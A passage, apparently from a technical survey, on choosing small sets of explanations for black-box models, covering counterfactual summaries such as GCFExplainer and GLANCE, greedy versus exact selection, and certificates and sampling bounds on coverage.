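Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, object that a dataset with many features covers only a negligible share of the possible inputs. A feature set that fits the dataset may therefore miss how the model works, especially where features interact.

Their "Synergy Trap" shows how greedy selection can fail. The model outputs 1 whenever feature A is 1, and otherwise its output depends on whether the sum of several other features is even or odd. Without any features, two random inputs get different outputs with probability 3/8, and knowing A reduces this error to 1/4. None of the other features helps until all of them are in the set, so greedy selection tends to take A and stop. With at least three features to find, it ended with an error of 1/4 in 28 of 30 runs.

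Koriche and Bounia's method runs the model on many artificial inputs and estimates how much of the variation in its output comes from each combination of features. It found the full set in all 40 runs. With high probability, its error is within a chosen margin ε of the lowest possible error for the same number of features.

On real data, greedy selection did much better. Across five datasets, it found the best feature set in 110 of 150 runs, compared with 138 for the new method, but greedy selection's error was never more than 0.018 above the lowest possible. It took a fraction of a second, while the new method took 4 to 41 minutes to choose five features. Few users would wait that long for so small an improvement unless they had reason to expect strong interactions.

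These experiments don't test the objection about sparse data, because the greedy method used 5,000 fresh random inputs for each candidate feature, not a small fixed dataset. They show only how much choosing features one at a time can increase the error. The new method's guarantee was also weak with ε set to 0.35. For a model with two classes, no feature set has an error above 0.5, so even the empty set meets the guarantee whenever the lowest possible error is 0.15 or more. With a budget of three features, the lowest possible error was that high on three of the five datasets.

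Koriche and Bounia also assume that features are independent and allow every combination of values. For COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, their best set of three tests includes both "age above 31" and "age category: less than 25". The artificial inputs used to get that result include people who are both over 31 and under 25.

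## Summaries of counterfactual explanations: covering people or graphs with a few changes

A bank that turns down 10,000 loan applicants could give each of them a counterfactual explanation, such as "earn £15,000 more a year", but 10,000 explanations are too many to learn from. A summary instead lists a few changes that would each work for many people without being too hard to make. Coverage is the share of people for whom at least one of these changes would work.

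Choosing changes differs from choosing rules or linear models because people have to carry the changes out, so the effort required matters. The possible changes are also usually too numerous to list, so there is no ready-made pool of candidates to choose from.

### Three changes for six applicants

Suppose a bank has rejected six applicants and wants to publish two pieces of advice.

| Change | Cost to the applicant | Works for applicants |
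|---|---|---|
| Repay £1,000 of debt | 1 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Ask for £5,000 less | 2 | 3, 4, 5 |
| Earn £10,000 more | 5 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |

If each applicant uses the cheapest change that works, the three possible pairs compare as follows:

| Pair | Applicants helped | Average cost for those helped |
|---|---|---|
| Repay debt, ask for less | 5 | 1.4 |
| Repay debt, earn more | 6 | 3.0 |
| Ask for less, earn more | 5 | 3.2 |

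The last pair is a bad choice because repaying debt and asking for less helps as many people at less than half the cost. The choice between the other two pairs depends on how much helping applicant 6 is worth. Greedy selection for coverage ignores cost. It picks "earn more" first and then "repay debt", a pair that helps everyone.

### GCFExplainer and the search for molecules

Huang, Kosan and colleagues (2023), in *Global Counterfactual Explainer for Graph Neural Networks*, summarise counterfactuals for models that classify graphs, such as molecules made of atoms and bonds. Their method, GCFExplainer, looks for graphs that the model accepts and that resemble many rejected ones. For instance, one model labels formaldehyde as mutagenic but formic acid as harmless, and a few edits turn the first into the second. The distance between two graphs is the smallest number of edits that turns one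 into the other, adjusted for the graphs' sizes. An accepted graph covers every rejected graph within a distance θ, and GCFExplainer tries to cover as many rejected graphs as possible with k accepted ones.

Huang and colleagues prove that this is NP-hard by translating any maximum coverage problem into one about star-shaped graphs, which have a central node surrounded by outer nodes:

1. Each element becomes a star with that element's label on one outer node. The model rejects these stars.
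2. Each set becomes a star with a special mark at the centre and the labels of all its elements on the outer nodes. The model accepts only these stars.
3. A single edit can add any number of labels or delete any number, but can't do both. The limit θ is one edit.

If an element belongs to a set, one edit turns the element's star into the set's star, because the edit only has to add labels. If the element doesn't belong, its own label must also be removed, which takes a second edit. Each accepted star therefore covers exactly the elements of its set, and the best k stars correspond to the best k sets.

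The model in this proof accepts only a short list of graphs. With real molecules, the number of graphs within θ grows exponentially as θ increases, so finding good candidates is a separate problem, and it is hard even for a single case. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) proves that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a counterfactual whose cost is within even an exponentially large factor of the lowest. The result holds for simple neural networks, sums of decision trees and nearest-neighbour models with discrete inputs.

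GCFExplainer searches for candidates with a random walk that makes one edit at a time. The walk favours graphs that the model is likely to accept and that cover many input graphs or cover ones the current candidates miss. It also favours accepted graphs it has visited before, so its visits concentrate on a few graphs in each region. At each step it has a 10% chance of jumping back to an input graph, usually one that few candidates cover. After 50,000 steps, the most visited accepted graphs form the candidate pool, and greedy selection picks k of them.

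### Greedy selection can't make up for a poor pool

As with GEPC, the greedy guarantee applies only to choosing among candidates the search has found. If the best ten graphs in the pool cover 30% of the molecules, greedy selection of ten covers at least 19.5%, but ten graphs that the walk never visited might have covered 90%.

Huang and colleagues ran the same greedy step on several pools, which shows how much the search matters. Two pools came from RCExplainer and CFF, methods that find a counterfactual for each graph separately, and a third consisted of accepted graphs already in the dataset. Since ten greedy choices cover at least 65.1% as much as the best ten, dividing the greedy coverage by 0.651 gives an upper limit on the coverage of any ten graphs from the same pool. The table gives this limit for the best of the three rival pools on each dataset.

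| Dataset | Greedy coverage, best rival pool | Limit for any ten graphs from that pool | Greedy coverage, GCFExplainer's pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCI1 (anticancer activity) | 17.6% | 27.0% | 27.9% |
| Mutagenicity | 32.0% | 49.1% | 37.1% |
| AIDS (activity against HIV) | 9.0% | 13.8% | 14.7% |
| Proteins (enzymes or not) | 8.7% | 13.4% | 10.9% |

On NCI1 and AIDS, even the best possible selection from the rival pools would have covered less than the greedy selection from GCFExplainer's pool. This assumes that the greedy step used the same θ as the reported coverage. On the other two datasets, a better selection from the rival pools might have matched GCFExplainer's coverage.

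A counterfactual that suits one molecule can be too specific to cover others. In an example from the AIDS data, four similar molecules each had a counterfactual two edits away, but each counterfactual was more than five edits from the other three molecules. GCFExplainer found one counterfactual within four edits of all four molecules.

Coverage also depends on the quality of the walk. When Huang and colleagues removed the scores that steer it towards promising graphs, coverage on NCI1 fell from 27.9% to 13.3%. Greedy selection takes less than a second, so extra computing time is better spent on the search. Even in the best results, ten graphs cover only 11% to 37% of the inputs, which is far from a near-global explanation.

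Coverage had stopped rising by 50,000 steps, but a walk's coverage can level off even if it hasn't found the best graphs. *GCFX* (Hu and Liu, 2026) replaces the walk with a neural network that generates counterfactual graphs, then selects a small subset. It reports higher coverage than existing methods, which suggests that the walk misses good candidates.

### Edits that many molecules share

GCFExplainer's summary lists target molecules, but two molecules may need quite different edits to become the same target. Fournier and Medya (2025), in *COMRECGC*, look for shared edits instead, such as removing an NO₂ group from mutagenic molecules. They represent each graph as a list of 64 numbers and each change as the difference between two lists. They treat changes close to a common centre as the same change.

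The search uses several walkers that start from different molecules. One walker, the leader, moves towards a graph that the model is likely to accept, and the others make the edits that bring their overall change closest to the leader's. The method then clusters the changes and greedily selects up to 100 clusters.

With the same clustering and greedy selection, coverage on Mutagenicity was 20.6% using GCFExplainer's candidates and 51.8% using those from five walkers. By the calculation above, no choice of 100 clusters from GCFExplainer's candidates could have covered more than 32.5%, so part of the difference comes from the search for candidates. The same is true on NCI1 and AIDS, but the calculation can't show whether it is true on Proteins. Fournier and Medya acknowledge that it is unsurprising that a search designed to find shared changes finds more of them.

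The definition of "the same change" matters just as much. Doubling the permitted distance from a cluster's centre raised coverage on Mutagenicity from 51.8% to 90%, but the changes in each cluster were then less alike, so the summary was less precise.

Once the search has produced the candidates, choosing clusters from them is a maximum coverage problem, so the 1 − 1/e guarantee holds for that choice. Fournier and Medya found no guarantee that applies to the search, because the known theorems about walks of this kind assume a symmetry that this one lacks.

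They also study a version with separate budgets for counterfactual graphs and shared changes, where returns no longer have to diminish. Suppose the budget allows two changes, and the two graphs already selected each cover one molecule through a different change. Two other graphs each cover another molecule, both through a third change. Adding only one of them gains nothing, since the third change would have to replace one that covers just as many molecules. Adding both raises coverage from two molecules to three.

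Fournier and Medya state a guarantee of 1 − e^(−1/R), where R is the number of changes allowed, under the extra condition that every added graph must increase coverage. For 100 changes, this guarantees about 1% of the best coverage. They don't use the algorithm that the guarantee applies to. The inequality in their proof also contains a factor for the number of graphs, but the theorem omits this factor, so the true guarantee may be even weaker.

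### GLANCE: a few actions for many people

A pool made up of each individual's smallest change can be a poor one to choose from, for people as well as for molecules. Suppose one applicant could get a loan by earning £4,000 more and another by owing £4,000 less, but neither change works for the other. Earning £3,000 more and owing £3,000 less might work for both, but the pool would not contain this compromise.

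Kavouras, Psaroudaki and colleagues (2024) make this argument in *GLANCE* and treat the problem as a trade-off between effectiveness (the share of people helped), average cost and the number of actions. They prove that the problem is NP-hard even with a finite list of actions. The proof turns each set in a maximum coverage problem into an action that works for the set's elements, and it does not involve costs.

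Their main algorithm, C-GLANCE, is a clustering heuristic:

1. Divide the rejected people into many small clusters and generate several different actions that would work for the centre of each.
2. Merge the two clusters with the most similar people and actions, pool their actions, and repeat until only the permitted number of clusters remains.
3. From each cluster, keep the action that works for most of its members.

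A second algorithm, T-GLANCE, divides people with a decision tree, so that each person can see which action is meant for them. Neither algorithm has a proven bound. The third step of C-GLANCE ignores whether an action helps people in other clusters. Greedy selection from all the generated actions would account for this, and four greedy choices would reach at least 68.4% of the best effectiveness that any four of those actions could achieve. None of the five competing methods in the experiments selects greedily from C-GLANCE's candidates.

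The results for a neural network on the Adult income data show the trade-off. Fast AReS selects if-then rules, while GLOBE-CE moves people in a shared direction by different amounts, and each amount counts as an action.

| Method | Actions | People helped | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast AReS | 4 | 12.4% | 1.0 |
| GLOBE-CE | 4 | 99.9% | 4.2 |
| C-GLANCE | 4 | 100% | 4.6 |
| T-GLANCE | 4 | 100% | 4.4 |
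| GLOBE-CE without a limit | 322 on average | 100% | 1.2 |

Fast AReS looks cheap because it helps few people, and GLOBE-CE can help everyone cheaply only by using hundreds of actions.

Across five datasets and three kinds of model, C-GLANCE always helped at least 95% of people with four actions. In 39 of 72 comparisons with competing methods, it was at least as good on both effectiveness and cost and better on at least one. The competing method had that advantage in one comparison. C-GLANCE usually took less than five minutes, whereas the competing method CET had not finished on the Adult dataset after 20 hours.

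A method that helps 98% of people needs no guarantee of effectiveness, because no other method could do more than two percentage points better. Cost has no such obvious limit, so although Kavouras and colleagues call their solutions near-optimal, comparisons with other heuristics can't establish how far the costs are from the lowest possible.

### How cost changes the problem

The simplest way to include cost is to set an upper limit on it. In the loan example, a limit of 3 excludes "earn more", and the other two changes help five applicants. The problem is still maximum coverage, so greedy selection keeps its guarantee. GCFExplainer's distance limit θ works the same way.

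GLANCE's average cost, by contrast, can rise or fall as changes are added, because it counts only the people who are helped. "Repay debt" alone has an average cost of 1. Adding "earn more" raises the average to 3, and then adding "ask for less" lowers it to 2. The greedy proof doesn't apply to a score like this. A method can also lower its average cost by leaving out the difficult cases.

A penalty for each person left without help avoids both problems if the penalty is at least as high as the cost of any change. The total cost then never rises as the selection grows. This cost has the same mathematical form as proxy loss, so greedy selection achieves at least 63% of the best possible reduction. In the loan example, repaying debt and asking for less has a total cost of 7 plus one penalty, while repaying debt and earning more costs 18. If the penalty is below 11, the first pair has the lower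 total cost, even though it leaves applicant 6 without help.

An organisation that pays for the changes itself may have a total budget. Tian and Srivastava (2026), in *Generating Intervention Hypotheses using Explainable Explanations on Graphs*, choose interventions for people at risk of suicide by the number of new people covered per unit of cost. This rule can fail badly on its own. With a budget of 10, it would select an intervention that costs 1 and covers two people before one that costs 10 and covers ten, leaving too little for the second. Their algorithm therefore compares the final selection with the best single intervention and keeps whichever covers more people.

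Tian and Srivastava also give a conditional guarantee for the greedy search that builds each person's counterfactual. If the effects of separate changes add up to within 10% at every step, five greedy changes achieve at least 49% of the greatest possible reduction in predicted risk. In 5,000 random trials, most but not all combinations met this condition. The guarantee applies to each person separately, so it doesn't ensure that the resulting candidates will suit many people.

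### FACEGroup: greedy selection against an exact solver

*FACEGroup* (Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues, 2025) uses summaries to check whether a model makes it harder for some groups to get a good outcome. Every counterfactual has to be a real data point that a person could reach in small, feasible steps, so it can't require someone to become younger or change race, for example.

Without these restrictions, GLOBE-CE covered 99.8% of the rejected people in the Adult data with 421 counterfactuals, but only one of them had a feasible route leading to it. FACEGroup covered 94% of women and 97% of men with five counterfactuals for each group, and needed nine to cover all the women and 12 to cover all the men. But these figures leave out people with no feasible counterfactual, who are arguably the worst off.

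Fragkathoulas and colleagues solve two versions of the problem, each with an integer program and a greedy method. The first version maximises coverage under a cost limit. Both methods achieved similar coverage, and greedy selection was much faster, but the paper shows these results only in charts and doesn't state the size of either gap. The greedy summaries were also shorter. The integer program's objective doesn't favour using fewer than k counterfactuals, so it may include superfluous ones. A second run could remove them by minimising the number of counterfactuals while keeping coverage the same.

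The 1 − 1/e guarantee applies to this version if greedy selection counts only newly covered people. (The printed formula counts everyone a candidate covers, including people already covered, which is probably a slip.)

The second version fixes the share of people to cover and minimises the highest cost to any of them. Here the integer program consistently found lower costs than the greedy method, even though Fragkathoulas and colleagues stopped it after 30 minutes. The greedy method starts from an arbitrary counterfactual and repeatedly adds the one furthest from those already chosen. Because the starting point is arbitrary, they averaged its results over 100 runs.

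They state that the greedy cost is at most twice the lowest possible. This is true of the classical k-center problem, in which the centres come from the same points that need covering, but the guarantee fails when the centres come from a separate set. Suppose everyone is at 0 on a line, the possible counterfactuals are at −100, 1 and 100, and two can be chosen. If the greedy method starts with 100, it adds −100 next, and the highest cost is 100 instead of 1. A safer method would choose people who are far apart, then pick the counterfactual nearest to each of them. When everyone must be covered, this keeps the highest cost within three times the lowest possible, as long as costs behave like ordinary distances.

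### When people act on the explanations

A bank may also choose explanations for its own benefit. In *Decisions, Counterfactual Explanations and Strategic Behavior* (Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2020), rejected applicants follow an explanation's advice only if the benefit to them outweighs the effort. The bank keeps at most k explanations, partly to protect its trade secrets. It gives each applicant the explanation that would make repayment most likely, out of those the applicant is willing to follow, even if an easier one would also have led to a loan.

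Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez prove by reduction from set cover that choosing the k explanations that bring a bank the most profit is NP-hard. For a fixed lending policy that favours applicants who are more likely to repay, profit is monotone and submodular, so greedy selection achieves at least 1 − 1/e of the highest possible profit. If the bank chooses its policy at the same time, adding an explanation can reduce profit. A randomised version of greedy selection then achieves at least 1/e, or about 37%, of the maximum on average.

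On credit-card data, greedy selection of 32 explanations favoured the largest age groups and produced none for people aged 60 or over. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez then limited the number of explanations for each age group, which left some for older people and spread the improvements more evenly. The limits lower the guarantee from 63% to 50% of the best profit possible under them.

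## What the cases share, and what is lost without a performance guarantee

The table compares the six main cases. GEPC stands for the methods that explain image classifiers, and GCFExplainer for those that summarise counterfactuals.

| Method | What it chooses | Objective | Algorithm | Proved guarantee | What the guarantee is about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submodular pick | Inputs whose LIME explanations a person will read | Feature coverage | Greedy selection | At least 63.2% of the best | Which important features the reader sees |
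| GLocalX | Nothing; it builds new rules | Fidelity and short rules, one merge at a time | Merging, then a filter | None | – |
| Li and colleagues' integer program | Explainers with a radius | Radius coverage with a fidelity floor | Exact solver | The best possible, if the solver finishes | Data points near a chosen centre |
| ExplainReduce | Explainers that can make predictions | Loss coverage, proxy loss or a mix | Greedy selection | At least 63.2% of the best coverage, loss reduction or mixed score | Prediction errors on the data used for selection |
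| GEPC | Expressions that name image parts | Fewest expressions that cover a class | Greedy set cover | At most about ln n times the smallest number | Length of the list |
| GCFExplainer | Accepted graphs close to rejected ones | Rejected graphs within a set distance | Random walk, then greedy selection | At least 63.2% of the best | Choice among the graphs that the walk found |

Every method except GLocalX picks from a list of candidates and scores a selection by what its members cover or how much error they remove. The 63.2% in three of the rows comes from the same theorem. All five guarantees apply only to the listed candidates and the data used for selection.

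### What a user can't find out without a guarantee

Suppose five explainers cover only 45% of a hospital's patients. The hospital may need better explainers or a larger budget, or a longer search of the same pool might find a better five. If greedy selection chose the five, its guarantee limits how much a longer search could help. Five greedy choices cover at least 67.2% as many patients as the best five, so no five explainers in the pool can cover more than 67% of patients. If a heuristic without a guarantee chose them, the best five might cover every patient. GLocalX has no such guarantee, so when its fidelity is low, users can't tell whether the cause is the local rules or the way they were merged.

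Comparisons between explainers have the same problem. Suppose a heuristic covers 70% of the data with LIME explanations and 75% with small decision trees. The trees may be better candidates, or the heuristic may have come closer to the best selection with them. The greedy guarantee is too weak to settle this, since a greedy selection can cover 70% even when the best selection covers all the data. An exact solver settles it by finding the best selection for each explainer. When Li and colleagues ran their integer program on both kinds of explainer for the five-class Parkinson's task, the trees improved coverage by 5% on average. If the solver finished both times, the improvement did not come from the selection.

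Users also compare coverage across budgets. If it hardly rises between five explainers and ten, five may be enough, or the heuristic may have failed to find a better set of ten. A plateau is more informative with greedy selection, because the gain never grows from one step to the next. If the sixth choice adds 1% of the data, no other explainer in the pool could have added more at that step, so any ten explainers cover at most ten percentage points more than the first five greedy choices.

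An auditor may want to know whether a group of patients had to go without an explanation. If no candidate in the pool covers them, they did, and the auditor can check this without a performance guarantee. More often some candidate does cover them, and the auditor needs to know how much coverage the hospital would lose elsewhere by including it. An exact solver can maximise coverage twice, with and without a requirement to cover the group, and the difference is the loss. A heuristic can also run twice, but if its errors have no bound, the auditor can't distinguish a real trade-off from a poor second run.

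### Certificates for a finished selection

For monotone submodular objectives, a user can recover much of this information after making the selection. Let S be any selection, F(S) its value, and the remaining gain of an explainer the amount it would add to S. Then

best value of any k explainers ≤ F(S) + sum of the k largest remaining gains

Chakrabarty and Cote (2023) give a short proof in *A Primal-Dual Analysis of Monotone Submodular Maximization*. Because F is monotone, adding the best k explainers to S gives a selection worth at least as much as those k alone. Because returns diminish, those k add at most the sum of their separate gains, which can't exceed the sum of the k largest gains in the pool. The best k are therefore worth at most the value of S plus the k largest gains. *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010) traces such bounds to work by Minoux in 1978 and notes they can be much tighter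 in practice than the general guarantee.

In the eight-point example, greedy selection may pick A and then B, which together cover six points. The only explainer left, C, would add two, so no pair can cover more than 6 + 2 = 8 points. The user therefore knows, without having to find the better pair, that the selection reaches at least 75% of the best coverage.

The calculation takes little compute. After choosing five explainers from 500, the user must compute 495 more gains, compared with 2,490 for the selection itself. Gains left over from earlier steps also give a valid, though looser, bound, because a gain never increases as the selection grows. The same formula works for any selection, including explainers picked by clustering or by hand.

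Chakrabarty and Cote show that the certificate from a finished greedy selection is always at least 50%, but it can fall below the general guarantee because the k largest remaining gains can add up to as much as the selection is already worth. The remedy is to compute the bound at every step, starting from the empty selection, and keep the lowest. Greedy selection already calculates the gains this requires. The lowest bound always certifies at least the general guarantee, because each greedy step closes at least 1/k of the gap between the selection's value and that bound, just as it does for the gap to the best selection's value.

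Near-duplicates can also make the certificate too cautious. Suppose five greedy choices cover 830 of 1,000 points. Ten almost identical explainers would each add the same 25 points, and no other explainer would add more than ten. The simple bound counts those 25 points five times, which gives 830 + 125 = 955 and certifies 87% of the best possible coverage. *Instance Specific Approximations for Submodular Maximization* (Balkanski, Qian and Singer, 2021) avoids much of this double counting by limiting how many different points five explainers could add. Each uncovered point gets a weight of at least 1/s, where s is the largest number of new points added by any explainer that covers it. The points can be weighted so that one explainer adds a total weight of at most 1, and five add at most 5. The 25 shared points weigh 1/25 each, or 1 in total. The remaining weight of 4 allows at most 40 other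 points, at 1/10 each. The bound falls to 830 + 25 + 40 = 895, which certifies 93%. The general guarantee would only limit the best five to 1,235 points, which is more than the 1,000 in the data.

For proxy loss, the same reasoning gives a lower limit equal to the current loss minus the k largest remaining reductions. In the small matrix for ExplainReduce, greedy selection picked A and B, with a total loss of 7. C would reduce this by 3 and D by 2, so no pair can have a total below 2. Starting from A alone gives a better limit. A's total is 12, and B, C and D would reduce it by 5, 3 and 2, so no pair can have a total below 12 − 8 = 4. The best pair has a total of 6. The limit therefore allows an improvement of 3 over the greedy pair when only 1 is possible, but it does rule out a pair with almost no error.

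### How tight certificates are in practice

Balkanski and colleagues tested their full method on eight problems, including choosing social-network users, places for drivers to wait, films to recommend and temperature sensors. The method almost always certified that greedy selection reached more than 85% of the best value, and often more than 95%. On two coverage problems, they also found the exact optimum by integer programming. Greedy selection reached more than 99% of it on one and between 95% and 98% on the other. Part of the gap between the certified percentages and 100% therefore comes from loose bounds.

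None of the eight was a pool of explainers. The certified figures were usually lowest at small budgets above one, where explanation methods operate, and tended to rise again at larger budgets. Explainer pools also have more near-duplicates than most collections, so the simple bound will probably be loose and a refined one is probably worth computing.

*Data-dependent Evaluations for Budgeted Submodular Maximization* (Zhang, Tang and Tang, 2026) extends certificates to candidates with different costs, which would suit a reader who limits the total number of conditions in a set of rules instead of the number of rules. The paper's greedy method makes selections the same way as Tian and Srivastava's method for choosing interventions. It guarantees only about 43% of the best value in the worst case, but the tightest certificates put it within 10% of the best value in most tests. The tests used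 700 problems from each of four datasets, with randomly generated costs. Bounds from a single selection could be loose, and bounds that combined all the intermediate selections were usually much tighter.

One of their refinements corrects for the simple bound counting twice as many explainers as the budget allows, because it credits the best selection with everything in S plus k further explainers. To stay within the budget, a selection that adds explainers to S must also drop some, and each one it drops loses at least the points that no other candidate covers. This refinement tightened the bounds considerably on one of the four datasets. It would probably help little in a pool where neighbouring explainers overlap heavily, because few points there depend on a single candidate.

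A certificate can also answer part of the auditor's question. Suppose the five chosen explainers cover six of 40 patients with a rare subtype, and the five largest remaining gains among those 40 are 4, 3, 3, 2 and 2. Any five explainers in the pool therefore cover at most 6 + 14 = 20 of these patients, so every possible choice would have left at least half the group without an explanation.

GLocalX can't have a certificate of this kind, because nobody can list all the rules that merging might produce. But a user could use a certificate to test whether merging was worthwhile. If GLocalX ends with eight rules, the user can compute an upper bound on how many inputs any eight of the original local rules could cover with the right label. If the merged rules exceed this bound, they do better than any selection of eight original rules could.

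### Compared with a solver stopped early

A solver stopped early also gives an upper bound. For coverage, even its first bound, which comes from a relaxed problem that allows fractions of explainers to be selected, is never worse than the simple certificate. For any starting selection S in the certificate, a relaxed solution covers at most the points S covers plus a fraction of each remaining explainer's gain, and those fractions add up to at most k.

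The two bounds can be equal. In the tetrahedron example, each of the four explainers covers four points, so two cover at most eight. This is the lowest bound from the simple certificate, given by the empty selection, and it is also the solver's first bound. Branching then lowers the solver's bound to seven, the number of points the greedy pair covers, while the certificate stays at 87.5% (7/8).

A solver's bound can therefore keep improving with more computation, unlike the simple certificate. But the certificate can be computed from gains alone, so it works for any monotone submodular objective, including ones with no compact linear form. For objectives without such a form, Chakrabarty and Cote cite an exact method that handled only 16 candidates. Coverage and proxy loss do have a compact linear form, so users of most methods in the table can choose either kind of bound.

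### What no guarantee for the selection supplies

A selection can be provably optimal and still consist of poor explainers. Filtering the pool by fidelity before selection removes the worst of them, but high fidelity doesn't identify one correct explanation, because many local models can fit the same data point about equally well, as Seppäläinen and colleagues point out.

Overlapping explainers can therefore disagree. Two formulas may both predict a loan decision accurately, even though one gives income a large weight and the other puts most of its weight on debt. Seppäläinen and colleagues suggest collecting every explainer in the pool that fits a given point, including the discarded candidates, and treating the spread of their weights as a measure of uncertainty. If the weight for income ranges from −0.2 to 0.5, a reader shouldn't rely on the 0.3 in the selected formula.

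The selected subset can also be unstable. In the x² example with a budget of one, the tangent at 2 and the tangent at 7 each cover five of the ten inputs, the most that any single tangent can cover, but they cover opposite halves of the data. A slightly different pool or tie-breaking rule could switch the result from one to the other. Balkanski and colleagues also found several near-optimal selections in their problems. Someone who repeats the analysis next year and gets five new formulas therefore can't conclude that the black-box model has changed. Repeating the selection on resampled pools would show how much the formulas vary even when the model stays the same.

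A guarantee doesn't make an explanation useful to people either. User studies have to measure usefulness, and the studies of submodular pick compared the method only with random picking. The budget measures reading effort only roughly, because it counts explainers and ignores their length. Koriche and Bounia cite psychological research finding that people can typically handle only four or five interacting variables at once. Five formulas with ten features each contain 50 weights, and even a rule system with five features of four values each has 1,024 possible combinations.

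### How far coverage can fall on new data

Estimating how many future inputs the explainers will cover requires a different kind of bound. Suppose a user fits 500 explainers to some data, then chooses five and measures their coverage on 1,000 other, independent data points.

1. Take one selection of five that the user fixed in advance. Its measured coverage is an average of 1,000 zeros and ones. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about such averages, the probability that it differs from the true coverage by more than ε is at most 2 × exp(−2 × 1,000 × ε²).
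2. The user may pick the selection after seeing these points, so the bound has to hold for every possible selection at once. There are about 2.55 × 10¹¹ of them. The probability that at least one is off by more than ε is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, 2.55 × 10¹¹ × 2 × exp(−2,000 × ε²).
3. For 95% confidence, set this to 0.05 and solve for ε:

ε = √(ln(2 × 2.55 × 10¹¹ / 0.05) / 2,000) ≈ 0.12

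If the chosen five cover 86% of the 1,000 points, their true coverage is somewhere between about 74% and 98%. This is called a uniform bound because it holds for all selections together, so it doesn't matter whether greedy selection, a solver or a person chose the five. The same formula gives these margins:

| Explainers in the pool | Budget | Data points | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 1,000 | 0.12 |
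| 500 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.16 |
| 500 | 5 | 10,000 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 5 | 100 | 0.33 |

The last row uses the dimensions of the exact comparison for ExplainReduce, where greedy coverage was one or two percentage points below the best. Even with 1,000 data points, the margin is several times larger than that gap. A solver can find the selection that covers the most data points in the sample, but a gain of one or two percentage points may not carry over to new data.

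The uniform bound is pessimistic, like the greedy guarantee. It counts the chance of error separately for each of 255 billion selections, although many of them contain nearly the same explainers and so have nearly the same coverage. The real error is probably well below 0.12 in most cases. Testing the final selection on another 1,000 points, reserved for that test, narrows the margin to about 0.04, because the bound then has to hold for only one selection.

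The condition that coverage be measured on other data matters more for some explainers than for others. SLISEMAP fits all its explanations jointly to the same data points, so measuring on those points would overstate their coverage. A LIME explainer depends mainly on one input and altered copies of it, so leaving the five chosen inputs out of the count removes most of the problem. The black-box model also shouldn't have trained on the points used to measure coverage, because it may behave differently on its training data. No bound of this kind helps if future inputs come from a different population.

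Koriche and Bounia's guarantee for choosing features allows for sampling error. Selecting explainers exactly on a large enough sample gives a similar guarantee. The selected set's true coverage is then at most two margins below that of the best five in the pool, because the sample can misestimate each set's coverage by up to one margin. Getting within five percentage points takes about 24,000 data points by the formula above. The black-box model supplies the outputs, so the data points don't need labels, and collecting them may be practical where the model already handles many cases.

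### Exact or greedy

Li and colleagues argue for exact optimisation in medicine. If a hospital leaves half of its patients without an explanation, it should be able to show that this wasn't due to a careless search. The extra computing time is also justified because the hospital makes the selection once and uses it for years, especially as filling the pool can take much longer.

But an optimal total doesn't determine who goes without an explanation, as the example of the two tangents with opposite halves of the data shows. A solver's clearest advantage is that it can impose conditions for particular groups of patients.

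For plain coverage, the case for greedy selection is stronger than the case against it. Greedy selection came within a few per cent of the optimum in the ExplainReduce tests, and the user can usually confirm with a certificate that little coverage is missing. Its speed matters most when the user repeats the selection. Testing stability on 100 resampled pools takes minutes if each run takes a few seconds, but more than a day if each takes 1,000 seconds. The evidence for greedy selection is weaker for proxy loss, where it left larger gaps on the training data, and a solver is worth trying if the certificate is loose.

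The uniform bound can also help the user decide whether to run a solver or collect more test points first. If the certificate leaves room for an improvement of two percentage points and the margin on new data is four, the user will learn more from collecting test points. If the certificate leaves room for 20 points, the user should run the solver first.
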